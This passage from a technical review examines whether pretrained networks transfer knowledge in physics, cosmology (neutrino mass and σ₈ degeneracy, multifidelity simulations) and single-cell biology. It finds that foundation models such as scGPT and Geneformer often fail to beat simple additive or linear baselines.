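The groups also used different tests. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes. They did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, or fine-tune them to predict forces and then look for a formula. Those tests would be the most direct way to find out whether the networks would use the force to learn something new. Their setting was also easier because the masses never varied. The "force" in their networks therefore depends on position alone, and they did not test the other part of Newton's law, the product m₁m₂.

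In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu describes Vafa and colleagues' original transformer as having learned Kepler's laws. The evidence for the ellipses, however, comes from the new networks, which used continuous coordinates and noisy training. The original model may have learned something less orderly.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the correct law "impossible to learn" without the added assumptions, which is stronger than the experiments justify. Liu's own post suggests training on more varied tasks as an alternative. Fitting ellipses works for one planet and one sun but fails for chaotic motion, to which Newton's law still applies, so training a network to predict both might make it more likely to represent forces. Nobody in these studies tested this. The restriction to two positions is also unsuitable for the many tasks that depend on events further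 back, and Liu recommends letting only some parts of a transformer work locally. The researchers chose two because they knew the form of Newton's law. With an unknown law, they would have had to try several context lengths without knowing which result to prefer.

Networks that control simulated machines can also perform well without predicting motion accurately. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three such systems on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon diverged from the actual motion.

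### From the standard universe to alternatives

Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, so they simulate many universes with different properties and train a network to infer those properties from the distribution of matter. The simulations take a lot of computation, and every new theory needs its own set. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this computation by pretraining a network on simulations of the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which the universe contains ordinary matter, cold dark matter and a constant dark energy.

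The network had at most three hidden layers. Its input was the power spectrum, 79 numbers that describe how unevenly matter is spread at different scales. Its outputs were five parameters of the standard model, including σ₈, which measures how strongly matter clumps together. After pretraining the network on up to 22,000 simulations, the researchers fine-tuned it on universes with an extra ingredient to estimate the new parameter as well.

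| Added to the standard model | Simulations available | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos with mass | 2,000 | lower total error, but little or no gain for neutrino mass or σ₈ |
| The same, with a more sensitive input | 2,000 | lower total error, but worse estimates of neutrino mass and σ₈ when simulations were few |
| A modified law of gravity, with neutrino mass | 2,048 | lower total error, but almost no change for the gravity parameter, neutrino mass or σ₈ |
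| Unusual patterns in the early universe, "equilateral" type | 1,000 | better estimates of most parameters |
| Unusual patterns, "local" type | 1,000 | no gain |

In the best case, with neutrinos and the ordinary power spectrum, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach a given total error. Pretraining helped even with only 2,000 pretraining simulations. It did not help with the local type, because those simulations kept the five standard parameters fixed and left little for the network to reuse.

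The tenfold saving applies to the error summed over all parameters, most of which belong to the standard model. A physicist measuring neutrino mass would have gained much less, because pretraining hardly improved that estimate.

### When a new parameter imitates an old one

The marked power spectrum, the more sensitive input in the table, gives regions different weights depending on their density. It contains more information about neutrinos, but it led to negative transfer for σ₈ and neutrino mass when there were few neutrino simulations.

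This is because the two parameters have similar effects on the distribution of matter. A lower σ₈ means less clumping, and heavier neutrinos also reduce clumping, especially at small scales. Physicists call such a pair degenerate, because the data look much the same whichever of the two has changed.

An invented example with simple numbers shows how this can mislead a pretrained network. Let σ stand for the clumping parameter and m for neutrino mass, and suppose that the clumping measured at small and large scales is

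S = σ − 0.5m and L = σ − 0.1m

In the pretraining simulations m is always zero, so S and L both equal σ. If S is the more precise measurement, the network learns the rule "σ = S". Now take a universe with σ = 0.8 and m = 0.2. Here S is 0.70 and L is 0.78, so the old rule gives 0.70, and the network has mistaken the effect of the neutrinos for a lower σ. Solving the two equations gives the correct rules:

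σ = 1.25L − 0.25S and m = 2.5(L − S)

These return 0.8 and 0.2. To learn them, the pretrained network has to change the weight of S in its estimate of σ from 1 to −0.25 and rely mainly on a measurement it had ignored. A network with random weights has no earlier rule to unlearn. Both can find the correct rules with plenty of simulations, but with only a few, the pretrained one may get stuck between its old rules and the correct ones.

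Krishnaraj and colleagues found a similar change in their network, which they describe as unlearning. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raises or lowers a prediction, to compare the network before and after fine-tuning on 50 neutrino simulations. Before fine-tuning, more small-scale clumping raised the network's estimate of σ₈. Afterwards, it lowered the estimate, and the network relied more on large scales.

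The reversal fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the correct rule in the example above also has a negative weight, so a well-trained network would show the reversal too. To test the explanation, the researchers would need to compare the pretrained network with one trained from random weights on the same 50 simulations, and check whether the pretrained network's remaining errors look like neutrino effects mistaken for changes in σ₈. Fine-tuning also used a lower range of learning rates than pretraining, which may have made the rules learned in pretraining harder to undo.

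### Adding an output for new physics

Krishnaraj and colleagues compared three ways to prepare a network for a parameter that doesn't exist in the pretraining data:

- Give the network spare outputs from the start. During pretraining, their values don't count towards the error. During fine-tuning, they become the outputs for the new parameters.
- Pretrain without spare outputs and add new ones with random weights before fine-tuning.
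- Narrow the last hidden layer to 10 units, freeze the pretrained network, and train a new network on those 10 numbers.

Spare outputs worked best and the frozen network worst. The frozen network was roughly as good as the others with fewer than about 100 new simulations, but worse with more. On the marked power spectrum, even its total error was higher than without pretraining. Pretraining had selected the 10 numbers for estimating the standard parameters, so they may not have distinguished the effects of neutrino mass from those of σ₈.

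Krishnaraj and colleagues call the spare outputs a bottleneck structure, though the term usually refers to a narrow layer like the one in the frozen network. They suggest that the outputs provide extra capacity for the new physics. But an output excluded from the error can't influence what the hidden layers learn, and its own weights change only through weight decay, which shrinks them. The spare outputs may have helped because they began fine-tuning with smaller weights than new random outputs, and so disturbed the rest of the network less. Chance differences in the search for training settings could also have contributed. The result favours letting the whole network adapt, but gives little reason to think that the spare outputs gave it extra capacity for new physics.

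### Pretraining on cheaper simulations

Transfer is easier when the simulations used for pretraining and fine-tuning have the same parameters and differ only in accuracy. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025) pretrained an image network on maps of dark matter from simulations that included only gravity. They then fine-tuned it on simulations that also included gas, stars and black holes and took more computing time. Pretraining reduced the number of these slower simulations needed by a factor of 8 to 15.

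Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, started from much rougher simulations. Each takes about 1 hour on a single processor, compared with 250 hours for an accurate simulation of gravity and 3,000 for one that includes gas. With the larger pretraining sets, they needed 5 to 15 percent as many accurate simulations to reach a given level of performance.

Pretraining also takes computing time, so the number of simulations can be a misleading measure of the total. Two thousand rough simulations take about 2,000 hours, less than one simulation with gas. With these included, the total computing time fell by a factor of 8.8 for gravity alone and 4.7 for all matter in the simulations with gas. A better pretraining set, 10,000 simulations of 9.5 hours each, takes 95,000 hours. That is more than the 70,000 hours training from scratch needed to reach the same level on gravity alone, so this set saved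 computing time only when the target simulations included gas.

Once about 400 accurate simulations were available, pretraining on the rough ones no longer improved the final result, much as Raghu and colleagues found with large sets of retinal images. Pretraining on the better set still improved it, so training from scratch had not extracted all the information in the power spectrum.

Gas could have caused negative transfer, as neutrinos did. Exploding stars and black holes push gas outwards, which also reduces clumping at small scales and can look like a lower σ₈. Yamamoto and Bayer thought this might cause negative transfer, but did not observe any. Their network only had to allow for these effects, not estimate their strength. It also used the ordinary power spectrum, which had caused no negative transfer with neutrinos either, so the marked power spectrum would be a harder test.

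## Foundation models of single cells

Physicists could compare a network's features with Newton's law or with the parameters of a simulated universe, but no comparable theory predicts how a cell will respond when an experimenter switches off one of its genes. Several teams have therefore tried to learn a reusable representation of cells from data. Other researchers then compared these representations with very simple methods, one of which uses only addition and subtraction.

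The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing. Active genes produce RNA molecules, and the technique counts the molecules it detects from each gene in each cell. This gives a table of counts with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Most entries are zero, partly because the technique misses many molecules. The total count per cell, called the sequencing depth, also varies for technical reasons. As Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues note in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), public databases hold such counts for more than 100 million cells.

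### Pretraining on gene counts

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers that process a cell roughly as a language model processes a sentence, with genes as the tokens. Both learn by filling in hidden parts of a cell, but they encode the counts differently.

scGPT's training data were 33 million normal human cells from various organs, according to University Health Network's *Generative AI for Cellular Insights*. The program sorts each cell's active genes into bins by their counts. It represents a gene as the sum of two vectors, one for the gene's identity and one for its bin. Training hides some of the values, and the model predicts them from the rest. An extra token gathers information about the whole cell, and its final vector of 512 numbers can serve as the cell's representation.

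Geneformer receives only an ordered list of genes for each cell. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Geneformer team, describes how the list is made. The method divides each gene's activity in the cell by its median activity across all the cells where it is active, then sorts the genes from the highest ratio to the lowest. Suppose a housekeeping gene, which nearly every cell needs, has an activity of 40 in one cell and a median of 50, while a regulatory gene has an activity of 3 and a median of 1. The ratios are 0.8 and 3, so the regulatory gene comes first despite its lower activity. Training hides 15 percent of the genes in the list, and the model has to identify each one from 20,271 possible genes. The 2021 version had 10 million weights and learned from about 30 million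 cells. The largest version in the 2026 paper has 316 million weights and learned from about 104 million cells.

Developers offer these models for several tasks. A small classifier can use a cell's vector to label its type. The vectors can also help to merge datasets, provided that cells of the same type lie close together even when different laboratories measured them. The most ambitious use is to predict how every other gene's activity will change when an experimenter turns one or two genes up or down. About 20,000 protein-coding genes make about 200 million possible pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory.

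### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks (GEARS and CPA) with deliberately simple methods for predicting the effects of gene perturbations. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear layer to convert these models' cell vectors into gene activities.

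The first dataset came from K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

One baseline predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added the two single-gene effects:

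ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here each y is a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is 3.0 in control cells, 4.0 with A turned up and 3.5 with B turned up, the prediction for both together is 4.5. Neither baseline used any data from the experiments on pairs.

The main measure of error was the distance between the predicted and measured activities of the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, and other measures gave the same overall result.

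The additive baseline is a hard test because it uses no information about how genes influence each other. Two genes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a model that has learned about interactions should do better in exactly those cases. But they are rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 genes differ from the sum by 0.5 each and the rest match it exactly. The additive baseline then has a squared error of 40 × 0.25 = 10. A model that predicts those 40 perfectly but is off by 0.11 on each of the other 960 has a higher squared error, 11.6.

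The models could therefore have some ability to predict interactions that the total error doesn't show, so the researchers also tested for it directly. They counted a predicted interaction wherever a model's prediction differed from the sum of the single effects by more than a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. None of the models detected interactions better than the baseline that predicts no change. That baseline differs most from the sum where the single effects are large, so it effectively predicts that large effects will partly cancel. This probably works because in the most common kind of interaction, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The models mostly predicted this kind too. They rarely predicted a joint effect larger than the sum, and were seldom right when they did.

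Fine-tuning included every single-gene effect that the additive baseline uses, so missing data can't explain the failure. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same activity regardless of which pair of genes the experimenters had activated.

### Predicting the effect of an untested gene

Addition is impossible when nobody has measured the single effects, and here pretraining ought to help most. A model trained on millions of cells might have learned that an untested gene works like one in the fine-tuning data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which experimenters had turned genes down, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. One baseline always predicted the average of the training experiments. The other was a linear model,

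Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Each column of Y holds the gene activities in one experiment, and b holds each gene's average activity over all experiments. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a gene that the experimenters turned down. W is a table of 100 weights that links the two descriptions. In the basic version, both descriptions come from the training data, so genes that rise and fall together across experiments have similar rows.

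None of the deep models consistently beat either the average or the linear model. The comparison did not include CPA, which can't handle untested genes, or scFoundation, which needed genes that most of these datasets lacked.

Replacing G with gene vectors from scGPT or scFoundation tested frozen transfer in the linear model. With these vectors, the model beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used its own descriptions. scGPT's vectors worked at least as well in the linear model as in scGPT itself, so they contained useful information, and the rest of scGPT's network added nothing to it.

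The one version that consistently beat all the others took P from experiments on another set of cells, using RPE1 to help predict K562 and K562 to help predict the other two datasets. Pretraining on experiments that changed genes therefore helped, while pretraining on ordinary cells gave only a small benefit over random vectors. This kind of transfer is easier, though, because the other dataset has to include an experiment on the same gene.

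Earlier papers had reported better results for the deep models partly because they used weak baselines. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any untested gene.

### Labelling and merging cells

Simple methods also do well at labelling cells. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) used testis cells of seven types from eight mammals, training on one species and labelling the cells of another. Their method ranks the genes within each cell, converts the ranks to standard scores and averages the scores for each cell type. A new cell gets the label of the average profile that fits it best, after a correction for the overlap between profiles. The method's mean F1 score was 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for the version they tested of TranscriptFormer,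 a newer foundation model. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, since they used logistic regression to classify the foundation models' vectors.

Souza and Mehta needed a longer pipeline, which also selected genes and reduced noise, for human cells from 26 tissues, where one tissue may contain more than 50 similar cell types. It averaged 0.887, and TranscriptFormer averaged 0.911. The paper's title is therefore too strong for this task, but TranscriptFormer's lead of 0.024 is small for a model that uses far more computation.

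How well foundation models merge datasets depends on fine-tuning. In one comparison that Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues describe, scGPT did very badly without fine-tuning, but was among the three best methods after fine-tuning with information about which experiment each cell came from. In another study, Harmony, an older correction method, usually beat several fine-tuned foundation models.

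*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that no single ranking of these models will hold everywhere. The study tested six models, including scGPT-spatial, a descendant of scGPT. Some of the data came from separated cells and some from tissue slices, where the position of each measurement is known. The researchers grouped each model's vectors without fine-tuning and compared the groups with experts' labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

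| Sample | Type of data | Best model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of the aorta | separated cells | scGPT-spatial | 0.87 |
| Dendritic cells (immune cells) | separated cells | scGPT-spatial | 0.47 |
| Bone marrow | separated cells | scELMo | 0.50 |
| Breast cancer | tissue slice | scELMo | 0.35 |
| Hippocampus | tissue slice | CellPLM | 0.13 |
| Embryo | tissue slice | CellPLM | 0.26 |

scELMo, which led on two very different samples, builds on written descriptions of genes. Further pretraining on the sample itself had mixed effects. It raised scGPT-spatial's agreement on dendritic cells from 0.47 to 0.68 and lowered it on breast cancer from 0.28 to 0.17. The low scores for the hippocampus may be partly the fault of the labels, which divide gradual changes in the tissue into separate regions.

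### Counts or mere detection

Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, asked how much these models gain from a gene's count beyond the fact that the gene was detected at all. In their November study, they gave pretrained models altered cells in which every detected gene had the same value. They also made a version with the genes' identities scrambled, to serve as the bottom of the scale, and calculated

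share kept = (altered − scrambled) / (original − scrambled)

If a classifier scores 0.80 on the original cells, 0.79 on the altered ones and 0.30 on the scrambled ones, the share kept is 0.49/0.50, or 98 percent.

For labelling cell types, scGPT and scFoundation kept 98 to 101 percent. For predicting the amounts of proteins on the cell's surface, scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer kept 97 to 99 percent. This is largely because of the measurements. In four collections of tissue samples, about two thirds of the nonzero counts were exactly 1, so a count often showed only that the gene was present. scGPT's binning also adds noise, because it randomly spreads genes with equal counts across different bins.

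The counts do carry some useful information. Shuffling them among a cell's detected genes lowered scGPT's labelling score by about five points, and a newer model called State kept only 89 percent of its performance when it had two labelled cells of each type. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the classifier for each kind of input, so their result shows how well a classifier can do when trained without the counts, not that the original classifier ignored them.

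Pretraining did contribute something. Pretrained scGPT labelled cells better than a standard linear method given only a list of which genes were detected, and that method did better than transformers that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves.

### The case for pretrained models

The experiments on turning genes up and down may have been an unfair test of Geneformer because they used laboratory cell lines. Geneformer's developers had left such cells out of pretraining because the cells' many mutations may change what their genes do.

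Measures of success can also give a high score to a model that predicts only the average effect across experiments. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that many different experiments change cells in the same general direction. In the RPE1 data, 46 percent of the altered cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25 percent of the control cells, probably because chromosome damage had stopped the altered cells from dividing. Suppose the average experiment changes the expression of two genes by (1, 1) and a particular experiment changes it by (1.2, 0.8). Predicting the average then gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true change, although it misses everything specific to that experiment.

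The averaging baseline thus succeeds partly because of a flaw in the scoring. The same flaw also raises the scores of the deep models, whose predictions resembled the average too. When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the specific part, they found that prediction is much harder than the usual measures suggest. Some methods partly recovered the effects for groups of genes with related functions.

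*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using 24 measures on 25 datasets. For single genes not perturbed in the training data, the correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, because a model can score well by reproducing an ordinary cell. Measures based on which genes changed separated the methods better. PerturbNet, which is not one of the large pretrained models, did clearly best on these, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the genes it predicted would change and those that did. scGPT's predictions drifted towards the average as fine-tuning went on. For pairs of genes whose single effects were known, adding those effects or using a linear model remained hard to beat.

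Pretrained models have done better in other settings. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining followed by fine-tuning beat training from scratch on small datasets and on cells unlike the training data, much as ImageNet features helped most when medical scans were scarce. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues report that the largest version of their model, Geneformer, beat fully trained standard classifiers without fine-tuning on four tasks about genes, such as identifying the targets of the regulatory gene NOTCH1. The 2021 version had needed fine-tuning for this. They were testing their own model, with three random seeds, but they also cite laboratory experiments that confirmed the role of a previously unknown regulator in heart muscle cells, first identified with Geneformer.

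Newer models may also learn from more than hidden genes. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) adds an explicit family tree of cell types to the training of a small transformer similar to Geneformer. The distance between two types is the total number of steps from each to their nearest common ancestor, so two subtypes of the same parent are two steps apart. Training pulls cells of one type together, pushes other types away, and rewards the model for ordering the distances between its vectors as the tree does. Guo and Henao report consistent gains over earlier models, especially without fine-tuning. Part of the gain probably comes from the cell-type labels used in pretraining, which scGPT and Geneformer did not have. The tree gives a stated meaning to the distances between cells, but not to the individual numbers in a cell's vector.

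Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that "the jury is still out" on how well foundation models predict the effects of changing genes, citing recent benchmarks with measures on which these models do better. Ahlmann-Eltze was also the first author of the 2025 study in which every model predicted less accurately than a simple additive baseline.

### Reading gene regulation from attention

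A transformer that treats genes as tokens computes an attention weight for each pair of genes, and the scGPT and Geneformer papers both present these weights as a way to discover which genes regulate which. If this worked, biologists could extract an explicit map of regulation from a network trained only to fill in gaps.

A model can fill in gaps without such a map. If gene C switches on both A and B, A and B will be active together even though neither regulates the other. A's activity still helps predict B's, so training rewards the model for linking them.

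*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer's attention weights against experiments that reduced a gene's expression. For each experiment, Kendiukhov used the weights between the altered gene and all the others to rank which genes were most likely to change. Kendiukhov compared this ranking with one based on simple correlation between genes and one based only on how much each gene normally varies from cell to cell. The table gives the AUC for each ranking, where 0.5 is chance.

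| Ranking based on | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variability of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |

(The K562 figure for variability comes from 151 experiments and the other two from 280.)

In K562 cells, attention was no better than correlation. Variability did better than both, even though it ranks genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down. Some genes evidently respond to almost anything, which is also why predicting the average effect works so well. When Kendiukhov combined variability with two other simple properties of each gene, the AUC was 0.895, and adding attention lowered it by 0.0004.

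The results for RPE1 cells don't fit the paper's title. Attention clearly did better than correlation there, so it must contain information beyond which genes are active together, though it still did worse than variability. In K562 experiments that increased gene activity, attention did worse than correlation, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.65.

Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads that best matched a database of known regulatory links. The AUC was then 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. The heads that best matched known regulation were therefore not the ones that mattered for this prediction.

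Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason for the match with the database. Some genes appear in many known links, so a method that simply gives these genes high scores will seem to have found regulation. The researchers split each head's attention into a general score for each gene and a remainder specific to each pair of genes. The general scores separated true links from false ones with an AUC of up to 0.80, while the remainder performed close to chance.

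They also worked out how little the pretraining task demands. For transformers they had trained themselves, they approximated the predicted activity of gene g in cell c by

average of g in the dataset + bᵍ + v₁ᵍu₁ᶜ + v₂ᵍu₂ᶜ + v₃ᵍu₃ᶜ

where bᵍ and the three v's are fixed for each gene, and the three u's summarise the cell. Beyond the dataset averages, this formula reproduced 80 percent of the variation in the transformers' predictions. Sequencing depth accounted for most of what the three cell summaries added. In pretrained scGPT, cell type mattered more than depth. Much of the skill of filling in hidden genes therefore requires knowing what kind of cell it is and how thoroughly the machine has read it, and no knowledge of which gene controls which.

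A linear probe recovered the three summaries from a middle layer of the network with an R² of 0.87. But when Zhang and colleagues swapped the summaries between two cells along the probe's directions, the swap transferred only 0.23 percent of the difference in output, less than swapping three random directions did.
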